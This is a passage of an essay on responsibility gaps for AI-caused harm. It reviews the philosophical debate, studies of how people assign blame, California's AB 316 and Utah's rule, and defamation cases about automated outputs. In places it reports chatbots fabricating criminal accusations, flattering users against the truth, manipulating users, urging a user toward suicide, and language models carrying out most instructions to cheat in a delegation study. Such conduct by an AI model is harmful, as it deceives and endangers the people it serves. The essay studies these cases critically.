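A better objection is that the control Himmelreich attributes to his commander is just control over whether to launch the drone, which no one doubted she had. The outcome she controls is that the drone flies and bombs some targets or none, which is bound to be true once it is in the air. Whether launching was wrong depends on the size of the risk and on what she knew about it, and Himmelreich deliberately sets aside the question of what she knew. His argument therefore shows that lack of control doesn't excuse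 the directory, but blaming it still requires the kind of evidence about foresight that the epilepsy case provides.

He also assumes that no two commanders control the same thing, but the directory and the developer may both control the risk. If the developer had withdrawn the model, or the directory had never launched the chatbot, the chatbot would not have accused anyone. Control over the risk is therefore no reason to hold one responsible rather than the other.

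### Careless deployers

Many discussions of the responsibility gap leave out how the people involved behaved. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes their behavior into account. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate what it might do. She cannot predict or control it, and it injures bystanders. She is surely to blame, and the vehicle's independence does not excuse her. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted someone to get hurt. Königs credits several other philosophers with the same observation about negligence, among them Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2018), who deny that the gap arises.

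Königs himself does not go that far. He argues that if believers in the gap say a machine's autonomy excuses everyone, including the careless and the malicious, their view is very implausible. Otherwise, they need to identify conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine does the damage but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the same. He finds no such account in the literature.

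Many versions of the builder's case fall outside the responsibility gap by this test. The manager who saw the chatbot invent criminal records and launched it anyway was reckless, and a company that launched it without testing was careless. The case could fall in the gap only if the directory took proper care.

John Danaher has written about a "retribution gap" between people's wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment. Königs reports that Danaher thinks mere negligence is not enough to justify retribution. Some philosophers of responsibility likewise doubt that a person deserves blame for something she never thought of. Königs has a good answer to this. If negligence is blameless, it is also blameless when it involves a lawnmower or a ladder, so the machine's autonomy is not what removes the blame.

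### More than one gap

Some of this disagreement arises because people expect different things from whoever is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the responsibility gap is a set of four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. By active responsibility they mean people's readiness to see preventing harm as their own job. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

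The builder's case is clearer if the question of responsibility is divided up. He may easily find someone culpable, such as the manager, and still get no proper explanation, because nobody can say why the model produced the word "fraud". Or the directory may give him a full explanation while no public body ever examines the matter. Inside the company, the staff who write the chatbot's instructions may think that accuracy is the developer's job, while the developer thinks it is theirs. Assigning more blame afterwards would not by itself make clear to either of them whose job it had been.

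### Answering without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there is usually too much responsibility around AI, not too little. He is concerned with answerability, and proposes a form of it that requires no fault, which he calls "strict moral answerability". A person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

- she caused it, or contributed to causing it; and
- she already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

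Kiener presents these conditions as sufficient, so people may be answerable in other ways too. His model case is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite meeting his obligation to take care. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. He bases this on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's reasons for protecting pedestrians become reasons to answer to the child's family.

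Unlike someone under strict *liability*, the driver can still avoid blame or legal penalties by showing that he was careful. Answerability also doesn't have to be divided the way a payment does. If ten people contributed to a crash, each is fully answerable, though the obligation may be stronger for those who contributed more.

In the builder's case, the directory seems to meet both conditions. It ran the chatbot, and as a publisher of information about local businesses, it ought to guard against false information about them. The developer probably meets both conditions too, as does any contractor that fitted the model to the website. The obligation condition keeps the list of responsible parties from growing endlessly. Someone who wrote a web page about fraud among builders may have contributed slightly to the model's choice of words, but had no duty to protect this builder from how a chatbot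 might use that page.

Kiener's view is controversial. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that the lorry driver is therefore not answerable. Kiener does not prove his account, but claims that it best explains what the driver owes the family. Someone who believes in the gap can also object that this kind of answer may have little substance. When the driver is plainly not at fault, Kiener accepts a short statement that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. The builder might receive much the same statement from the directory, the contractor and the developer, and feel no better off.

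However, Matthias cannot dismiss answerability as irrelevant. On his first page he says that calling someone responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper target of reactions such as resentment. The directory's staff can explain why they wanted a chatbot, what they tested and why they thought that was enough, without knowing how the model produced the word "fraud".

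### Chatbots as advisers

Philosophers developed these arguments mostly with weapons and vehicles in mind. Kiener opens with a case of harmful speech, in which Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny, but his detailed examples are about cars. Bertina and Shakeri apply Matthias's gap directly to language models that give personal advice.

Some philosophers find a responsibility gap at three levels. At the technical level, nobody can clearly explain what caused a model to produce one word rather than another. At the behavioural level, a model invents things and agrees too readily with its users because of its training, without having decided to deceive anyone. At the institutional level, responsibility is spread over researchers, product designers, service providers, regulators and users, each of whom can blame the complexity of the whole system. These philosophers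 call this "mutual deflection". It resembles what other philosophers call agency laundering, in which a company uses a machine to obscure its own part in a decision.

Bertina and Shakeri also argue that a model has no moral history. If it gives harmful advice in one conversation, it doesn't remember this in the next and isn't committed to doing better, so it makes little sense to treat it as something that bears responsibility over time. That is a good reason not to blame the model, but it doesn't excuse the directory, which can keep a record of complaints and change the chatbot's instructions. Bertina and Shakeri accept much of this. They note that memory, where a service has any, is stored in databases that companies run, and they say explicitly that there are responsible people and institutions in the background. They also say that their account of how the gap may play out is a theoretical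 model that still needs testing.

They have probably found a different problem, known as the problem of many hands. The handbook chapter explains it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had made an unstable ship. It was very hard to say how responsible each of them was, but it would be absurd to say that nobody was. The builder may face the same difficulty. It's a serious one for him because he can't see the contracts or the test results, but the remedy is evidence about who did what.

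Those who argue that no one is responsible also say that developers tune models to win users' approval, which sometimes rewards agreeing with a user over telling the truth. If so, this counts against a responsibility gap, because the resulting falsehoods come partly from a decision about what to reward, and the people who made that decision can be asked for their reasons.

### The careful deployer

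The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when the deployer did everything one could reasonably ask. Suppose a directory of builders foresaw that its chatbot might invent criminal convictions, and blocked the whole subject. It tested the chatbot with thousands of questions and found no accusations in the answers. Then a customer asks whether a builder is trustworthy, and the chatbot replies that it is not permitted to discuss his criminal record. He has none, but the customer assumes he does and hires someone else.

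The directory could be said to have foreseen this kind of harm too, if the harm is described as damage to a builder's reputation. But someone who believes in the gap can fairly ask who gets to choose the description. Almost any harm is foreseeable if the description is vague enough ("something might go wrong"), and almost none is if it includes every detail. Without a way to fix the level of detail, the claim that foreseeing the type of harm is enough can support any answer.

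One way to choose a description of the harm is to ask which one would have helped the directory choose a precaution. "Something might go wrong" suggests no precaution. "The chatbot may invent a conviction" suggests blocking the subject, which the directory did. "Refusing to discuss a conviction may imply that there is one" suggests wording the refusal differently. If nobody careful had thought of that, then on this test the harm was of an unforeseen type and the directory isn't to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

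This may be an accident rather than a responsibility gap. Königs's test for a gap is whether the machine's autonomy is what removes the blame, and here it doesn't seem to be. A receptionist who had been told never to discuss criminal records could have left the same impression. Matthias accepts that accidents of this sort have always happened. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either the harm is blameless, or the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

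Those who believe in the gap have one more reply, which concerns how often blameless harms occur. Sparrow can tolerate the occasional accident for which no one is responsible, but he objects to a way of fighting in which this is the typical result. If companies put chatbots everywhere, blameless harms might no longer be rare, and calling each one an accident would do little to console the victims.

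I think this is the best form of the argument, but it requires harms that are both common and new. Once the first builder has complained about the refusal, the directory knows about the problem, as does any other company that hears of the case, so the next builder's loss is foreseeable. To keep causing harm for which no one is to blame, a chatbot would have to keep going wrong in ways nobody had thought of. A general-purpose assistant, which people may ask about anything, could perhaps do that for some time. A chatbot that answers questions about local tradespeople can go wrong in far fewer unexpected ways. A responsibility gap is therefore most plausible for companies that offer general assistants, many of which also develop the underlying models, and least plausible for a deployer like the directory.

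### Whether a gap would be bad

Königs argues that even if there are responsibility gaps, they needn't worry us much. If gaps arise only where people were careful, careless companies can still be blamed, so companies still have a reason to take care, despite fears that gaps would make them careless. He also doubts that it is always unjust to make a blameless person pay for damage she has caused. Matthias never argues separately that it is, and for most of his article he treats moral responsibility and legal liability together.

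Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that one cannot believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, just as there can't be a calamity that bothers nobody. He may be right that the word "gap" suggests something ought to be there, but that doesn't settle what is missing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* suggests that holding people responsible serves to prevent further harm and affirm the victim's dignity, and says that both can be achieved in other ways. An engineer can fix the chatbot without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier. A prompt public correction might similarly affirm the builder's dignity. It wouldn't replace his lost income, though, and the Munich judges were worried about victims whom the law would leave without any remedy.

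Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. In a 2022 article he considers tragic choices, in which every option does some wrong and whoever decides must live with having done it. A hospital short of ventilators faces such choices. He thinks it can be a relief, and sometimes a good thing, to hand the decision to a machine and let no one carry the guilt. Even if he is right about hospitals, his argument doesn't excuse the directory, because inventing a fraud conviction didn't involve a tragic choice.

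## The argument that people must answer because the model cannot

Believers in a responsibility gap and their critics often agree that a chatbot cannot deserve blame. For Sparrow, that was one step towards the conclusion that nobody could fairly take the blame. Many other people think it settles who should take it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Only someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them can deserve blame.
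2. A language model cannot do this.
3. So a model never deserves blame for what it writes.
4. So the blame stays with the people who chose to use it.

The first three steps are fairly strong, but the fourth needs more support than it usually gets.

### Why a model cannot deserve blame

The philosopher Carissa Véliz defends the first three steps in *Moral Zombies* (2021). In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are much like zombies when it comes to morality. A zombie might say all the right things about cruelty, but it would not know what pain is like, and she thinks nobody can understand why hurting people is wrong without knowing that. If an algorithm feels nothing, its values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. It doesn't value anything, so it can't act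 for moral reasons.

On this view, greater accuracy or skill at discussing ethics would never make a model a proper target of blame, because it would still lack feeling. That standard is demanding, since a person who had never lost a job or any of their reputation could still see why the builder was upset at losing his job and some of his reputation. Véliz could reply that such a person has at least minded losing something else. A harder problem is that people often blame companies, which don't feel pain either. The usual answer is that a company acts through people who do. If so, the argument supports blaming particular people at the directory, such as the manager who approved the launch, but blaming the business that the builder wants to sue requires a further argument.

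Someone who only wants the builder to get his money may not need this argument. In *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter asking California's governor to sign a bill on AI liability, the Children's Advocacy Institute points out that an AI has no liability insurance or bank account. That would be true even if a chatbot understood every word it wrote.

### The missing step

Step 4 treats blame as a fixed amount, so that whatever the model can't take must fall on somebody else. But if a storm tears a slate from a well-kept roof and it lands on a car, the wind deserves no blame and the owner of the house may deserve none either. People who believe in the gap accept the first three steps but not the fourth. The fourth step needs facts about the people involved. The epileptic driver was to blame because he foresaw the danger and chose to drive, and his car's lack of understanding did not add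 to his blame.

The model's lack of understanding does remove one possible excuse for the deployer, that someone else chose to cause the harm. Suppose a rival builder breaks into the directory's system and types the accusation into the chatbot's replies. He knows what he is doing and could have refrained, so most people would put most of the blame on him, and the directory would have to answer only for its poor security. Another person's free and informed choice often reduces the blame on those who made the harm possible. If a chatbot can't make such a choice, its involvement doesn't reduce the directory's blame in this way, and the directory is as directly connected to the harm as if it had printed the accusation in a leaflet by mistake.

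This argument is enough to defeat Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It doesn't show that a deployer would be any less accountable for a chatbot that did understand, since companies also answer for employees who understand what they are doing.

### Blaming the computer

The excuse is older than chatbots. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, return to a 1996 article in which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of their number, warned that computers were wearing accountability away. She had taken her account of blame from another philosopher, Joel Feinberg. On this account, a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. Nissenbaum thought that four habits of the computer age kept people from seeing when these conditions held:

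- So many people work on a system that nobody can tell who caused the harm.
- Programmers treat bugs as a fact of life, which hides the possibility that someone was at fault.
- People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, so they stop looking for a person who should answer.
- Software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service, even where the blame is clear.

Véliz's argument deals with the third habit. If a computer isn't a moral agent, whoever blames it is either confused or evading the question. But a deployer who pleads that its model doesn't understand is usually not blaming the computer in that sense. Aesthetify, for example, never suggested that its chatbot was morally to blame. The plea is much closer to the second habit, with hallucinations in place of bugs. The deployer is saying that everybody knows such systems make mistakes and that nobody is at fault. Pointing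 out that a model can't bear blame doesn't answer this, since the company already agrees. The answer is that even if a model's errors are unavoidable, a company can still avoid letting the model answer questions about criminal records.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a related wrong in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Roughly, a company launders its agency when it hands part of a matter it is responsible for to a technology and credits that technology with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This hides the company's own part, so it never properly accounts for what went wrong. Suppose the directory advertises impartial AI answers about every builder in town, and later tells the builder that the AI made up his conviction by itself. The directory would then be treating the chatbot as having good judgement when it attracts customers,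 but none when someone complains.

Laundering is a further wrong, separate from any mistake a deployer makes with a chatbot, and it damages answerability. A deployer can use a chatbot, and even make a bad mistake with it, without laundering. A directory that gave the builder a full and honest account would be just as much to blame for the accusation, but it would not be laundering.

A company can try to avoid responsibility by claiming that its software has a mind, as well as by denying it. The Children's Advocacy Institute says a researcher complained to Glimpse AI after its chatbot urged a user to commit suicide. According to the institute, the company did nothing and replied that moderating such conversations would be "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts".

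### Agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a legal version of the argument in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Some legal claims depend on what someone intended or knew. AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so if liability depended on an intention behind a program's output, companies could escape it by replacing staff with software. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this with objective standards, which judge conduct by an external measure rather than by anyone's state of mind. A court might presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin speak of holding the AI agent to these standards, but they mean that the people and organisations who design, deploy and use it must meet them.

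This supplies the reason missing from step 4, which is that a company shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by choosing a worker that can't form intentions. The risk of this is limited because the state of mind that normally counts is that of the company's own people. A company could avoid liability this way only when the law requires knowledge and none of those people had it. Ayres and Balkin would change the rule for such cases, and whether that is wise depends on why the law requires knowledge.

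Their "objective standards" also range from reasonable care to strict liability. A directory that had blocked the subject of criminal records and tested thousands of questions would probably owe nothing under a duty of reasonable care, but might owe the builder his whole loss under strict liability. A chatbot has no intentions under either rule, so its lack of intentions can't be the reason for preferring one of them.

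### Which people, and for how much

Cooper and colleagues list four questions that any scheme of accountability has to settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The argument from the model's incapacity partly answers the first by ruling out the model. That leaves the directory, the developer, any contractor and the employee who wrote the chatbot's instructions as candidates, and perhaps also the customer who believed the chatbot without checking.

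Cooper and colleagues add that a scheme may pick someone who isn't directly responsible for the harm, because they can pay or are best placed to explain. In the builder's case, these reasons could point to different companies. The developer probably has more money, and knows more about how the model works, but only the directory can explain why a chatbot was answering questions about local builders. The argument that people must answer because the model can't doesn't help us choose between them.

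The argument also doesn't establish what these people owe. The builder might want an explanation, a correction, the profit on the lost job, or all of these. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names Nissenbaum among the writers who object to reducing responsibility to the question of who has to pay. She worried that nobody would step forward to answer, and a company can pay compensation without doing that.

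For the same reason, the argument gives little support to the view that a deployer should answer for *more* when its model doesn't understand. Under this argument, the directory is like a business whose equipment has hurt someone. Depending on the equipment and the harm, such a business may be liable only if it was careless, or even if it was careful.

### Whether people blame machines

Steps 1 to 3 are about who deserves blame. Experiments can measure whom people actually blame, and that blame could affect how companies behave. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students, who presumably knew how computers worked. Of these, 83% attributed decision-making, intentions or both to computers, and 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

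Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked whether people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. In the first study, 180 people read about incidents such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They then divided the responsibility among four parties, giving an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share.

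In the third study, Joo then varied the description of an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some of the 101 participants read that it was called Tony and was a "fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". They assigned 10% of the responsibility to the AI and 23% to the company. Participants who read about the same AI without a name or a hobby assigned 6% to the AI and 29% to the company.

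The evidence that a company can shed blame by giving its chatbot a personality is thin. If the shares of blame have to add up to 100%, a larger share for Tony must reduce somebody else's. The company's loss of six points was also only narrowly significant, and only on a one-sided test. In the second study, 163 people rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a name, an age and a dog raised its score from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's score was slightly higher too (6.0 against 5.6), though this difference may be due to chance. People seem to have blamed the AI more without blaming the company less when they were free to do so, so they may not share the unstated assumption in step 4 that the total amount of blame is fixed.

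Joo's results also suggest that a company that hopes the public will blame its chatbot is unlikely to help itself by saying the chatbot doesn't understand. People blamed an AI less when they saw less of a mind in it.

People may be readier to share blame with a machine when they are the ones in trouble. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three studies with 1,259 people in all. In one of them, 587 Americans imagined that either they or a stranger called Riley had to divide $10 with a partner, after consulting an AI adviser about whether an $8 to $2 split was ethical. Those who read about a selfish choice rated it on a scale from −50 to 50:

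| The adviser had called the selfish split | Own conduct | Riley's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves less harshly than Riley only when the machine had given them an excuse. When it had warned them, they judged themselves more harshly. In another study, 391 people judged the owner of a self-driving car that had hit a pedestrian after the owner chose its "Assertive" setting. They were slightly more lenient when they imagined being the owner (−32.6 against −36.0), and they also attributed slightly more agency to the car. Participants in these studies hadn't actually done anything wrong and had nothing to lose. A manager facing a lawsuit has stronger reasons to hold the machine responsible, so the bias could well be larger in practice, but these studies don't measure that.

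In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what chatbots write, which is closer to the directory's situation. They showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one of them manipulative, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. The answers depended heavily on the kind of manipulation. When a chatbot pretended to be an authority, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot hid how it had reached its answer, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. One participant said a disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area". Shi and colleagues think disclaimers led some people to see the company as partly excused, but also as trying to deflect blame. Their evidence is what people said in interviews. To find out whether a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" reduces blame, someone would have to show the same reply to some people with the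 warning and to others without it.

### Vague instructions

Blame matters to a deployer's incentives partly because people behave worse when they can avoid it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls that nobody else could see, paying them one cent for each point they reported. Some people made the reports themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The others had a machine do it, and could instruct it in one of three ways:

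- Of those who had to write down what the machine should report for each number, about 75% asked for honest reports.
- Of those who chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, about 50% did.
- Of those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% did.

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability, saying that a person who sets a dial to profit never has to tell the machine to lie.

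Whether the helper is a person or a machine seems to make little difference to how much cheating people ask for. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a die-roll task, they asked language models for about as much cheating as they asked of other people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, they asked the models for only slightly more. But the models complied far more often. People carried out between about 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, three of the four models tested carried out 98% of such instructions, and the fourth carried out 79%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about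 honesty did.

The directory, by contrast, gains nothing from slandering builders. But it may well want a chatbot that sounds confident and always gives customers an answer, and a manager can ask for that without asking for false statements. If companies could escape accountability whenever nobody had ordered the particular falsehood, they would have a reason to keep their instructions vague and avoid checking the results closely. An employee who understood what a fraud conviction meant might have refused to make one up. The directory may lose that check with a chatbot, and has to replace it with explicit prohibitions and tests.

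These experiments cannot show who *ought* to answer. If most people in an experiment blamed the model, they might be mistaken, just as the customer was mistaken about the builder. But the experiments are evidence about what would happen under a given rule, and they give lawmakers a reason to be wary of a rule that lets a company blame its model.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect in January 2026. Subdivision (c) still allows defendants to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

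If the directory were in California, this rule would cover the model's developer, any contractor who modified it, and both the directory and the customer, who used it. The customer might need the rule's permission to blame others if she had repeated the accusation online and the builder sued her. None of them may argue that the chatbot did it by itself, but each may argue that one of the others was at fault. Like the philosophical argument, the law requires the court to look for a responsible person or company but leaves other rules to determine which.

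The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), states the idea behind the law in terms that Véliz could accept: AIs "are not responsible actors", but tools that some people use and that affect others. The committee also reports that nobody seemed to have tried the defence that the law forbids in California, and that it would probably fail anyway. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in an analysis also called *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. For an example of someone trying it, both committees turned to a Canadian case about Air Canada's chatbot.

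### The opponents' case

Business groups opposed the bill, and the Assembly committee quotes two of them. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued that the bill would take away defendants' key arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked creating strict liability for any harm connected with AI. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, said the bill put "the cart before the horse" by restricting what defendants may argue before lawmakers had worked out how to divide liability between those who build models, those who build applications and those who use them. Both groups predicted that uncertainty would discourage investment.

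TechNet's objection was too strong even against the early version. With one excuse removed, a builder who sues for negligence still has to show that a careful directory would have acted differently, and the directory can answer with its test results. By June 2025, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a better objection. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they accepted the bill's aim but feared that a court might read it as excluding *any* evidence about how an AI had behaved, including evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence in response.

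The version before the committee did not say so, though. Subdivision (c) of the final text does, and it covers the three subjects the business groups had named. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, told the governor in September that Senate amendments had removed the opposition.

Chamber of Progress was right that the law restricts what defendants may argue without specifying how to divide liability, and the amendment doesn't address this. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one expects courts to divide liability using the ordinary rules on negligence and products. The Assembly committee did expect this, at least for the cases that had arisen so far.

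The law doesn't adopt Ayres and Balkin's proposal either. The Assembly committee cites their essay when asking how claims that require intent, such as fraud, should work if an AI causes the harm, but it leaves the question open. A company sued for fraud by a customer in California may still reply that none of its people intended to deceive him.

### Utah's narrower rule

Utah passed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act a year earlier, in 2024. Under the act, a company accused of breaking a statute that the state's consumer protection division enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act.

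Utah's rule covers a smaller area of law than California's. It would suit a case like Aesthetify's, in which a business's chatbot misled consumers about the business. It would do little for the builder, whose complaint is about his reputation, not a purchase. Within its area, however, Utah's wording gives defendants less room to argue. A Californian defendant might try to avoid the ban by claiming that its chatbot is a mere tool and so never acted "autonomously". That argument makes no difference in Utah, because the rule there doesn't mention autonomy.

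Federal law could displace both rules. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a law.

### Where "it did not understand" fits

California's law doesn't mention understanding. A company that says its chatbot did not understand what it wrote might be making the forbidden argument or a permitted one, depending on what it wants the court to conclude.

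If the directory denies liability because the chatbot put the sentence together from probabilities, with no human decision behind it, it is making the forbidden argument. Aesthetify said something very close to this in Hamm. A program that strings words together unsupervised acts "autonomously", even though the word usually suggests a clever machine, because it acts without human direction, and the statutory definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy. The directory couldn't avoid the ban by treating the chatbot as one of the other "entities" whose fault it may raise, since that would be the same argument.

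The directory might instead argue that because the chatbot doesn't understand, its mistakes are too strange for anyone to foresee. Subdivision (c) seems to allow this argument, since it concerns what the directory's people could have known, but there is some doubt. An earlier analysis, which the Assembly committee quotes, described a defendant's possible argument that an AI had acted unforeseeably as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". However, that analysis covered a version without subdivision (c), and a court would have to give the words of the final law some effect. The wording is also a little awkward because it lists foreseeability under affirmative defences, although the claimant normally has to prove it in a negligence case.

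The directory may make this argument, but the argument is weak if the directory knew its chatbot lacked understanding, because it then had reason to expect confident falsehoods. The argument would be stronger if the directory had good reason to think the chatbot could tell what it knew from what it didn't. For example, the developer might have promised that the model would decline to answer questions about people when it had no information. The directory could then use the model's failure as evidence against the developer, which subdivision (c) also permits.

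Finally, the directory may say that nobody on its staff knew of the sentence or suspected that it was false. California's ban on blaming the machine doesn't rule out this defense, because it concerns what the staff knew and would be just as relevant if a human freelancer had written the accusation. How much it helps depends on what the builder sues for, most obviously defamation.

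## Defamation: whose statement an automated output is

To sue the directory for defamation, the builder must first show that the directory published the accusation. Publication here means communicating a statement to someone other than the person it is about, so one customer reading the reply is enough. This is difficult to show because nobody at the directory wrote the sentence or had seen it when it appeared on the customer's screen.

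Courts faced a similar question long before computers. In English law, the owner of a newspaper counts as the publisher of every article in it, including those he has never read, because he has taken responsibility for the whole paper. A newsvendor who sells the paper with no reason to suspect a libel has a defence. A company whose software produces text that no human reads before publication could resemble either the owner or the newsvendor.

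### Search snippets in England

In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a company that sold distance-learning courses in computer game design sued over a web forum where people had called one of its courses a scam. It also sued Google, because searches for the course showed a short extract from the forum, or "snippet", containing the accusation. Mr Justice Eady regarded Google as a mere facilitator and held that it had not published the snippet, because a program had assembled it from another website's words in response to the user's search terms, and nobody at Google had played any part.

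The company's complaints to Google did not change Eady's view. The host of a website can delete a post, and a court may infer from a refusal that the host approves of it. Google could not delete anything from the forum and could only block particular web addresses from its results, and the same words might reappear at another address. Eady held that a search engine that was trying to block such addresses had not approved the words.

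It helped Google that no human there chose the snippet's words and that the words were somebody else's. Only the first is true of the accusation against the builder. If that were enough to keep the directory from being a publisher, a newspaper could stop being one by letting software write its articles. Eady's earlier test in *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), a case about internet access providers, suggests that it isn't enough. He required either some awareness of the words or a general responsibility for them, such as an editor has. The directory offers answers about builders under its own name, so it arguably has that responsibility even for answers its staff never see. By awareness, he also meant that of the company's people, and neither case depended on what any software understood.

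UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) takes a similar view of deployers. A platform that uses AI to generate content, and has editorial control over it, may be a primary publisher and directly liable. The blog adds that the defences of truth and honest opinion would probably fail for invented statements, because an AI cannot prove that it believed them. This explanation is wrong at least for truth, which a defendant proves by showing that the statement is true, whatever anyone believed. The directory would lose that defence because the builder has no criminal conviction.

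In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, published its final statement on harm from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects existing contract and tort rules to cover most cases. On defamation, Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* reports that the taskforce thinks who counts as a publisher in the AI supply chain depends heavily on the facts, and that publisher status may be easiest to establish for commercial publishers that use AI tools to generate content. The directory comes fairly close to that description, while a developer that only supplies the model seems further from it.

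### Autocomplete and links in Germany

German judges usually ask how directly a company has interfered with someone's rights. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer willingly contributes to it, for example by supporting or exploiting what someone else does. Courts expect less of indirect interferers, who generally have to act only after a warning.

Google's autocomplete function fell between these categories. It had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" to people who typed a company founder's name, and he sued. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions were Google's own, because its program had processed users' searches and connected the words. But the judges saw Google's conduct largely as a failure to prevent harm and wanted to avoid excessive liability. They limited its duty to what was possible and reasonable, which as a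 rule meant acting once it knew of a possible violation. Automated statements can therefore count as a company's own without making it liable until someone complains.

The same court was more lenient about ordinary search results in 2018. It held that Google does not adopt a web page as its own statement by linking to it, and has to act only when someone notifies it of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that no search engine could check every page it finds or question the authors.

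### The publishers' complaint in Munich

The claimants in LG München I were a publishing house with twelve imprints, and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publishing house's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, two searches with that word produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes", described dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. They cited an article that didn't mention the publishers, in which a law firm warned about another company.

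The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different, and some included a warning not to confuse the business with a dubious one mentioned in similar contexts.

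Google argued in court that its search engine automatically displayed other people's information, so it should have to act only on obvious violations. It said this was not one, because it had no way of knowing whether the publishers were connected with the dubious companies. It also submitted customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. The judges said that Google had to show that the damaging claims were true, and that reviews by unknown users did not show this. None of the reviews described customers being tricked into subscriptions.

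### Why the judges attributed the overviews to Google

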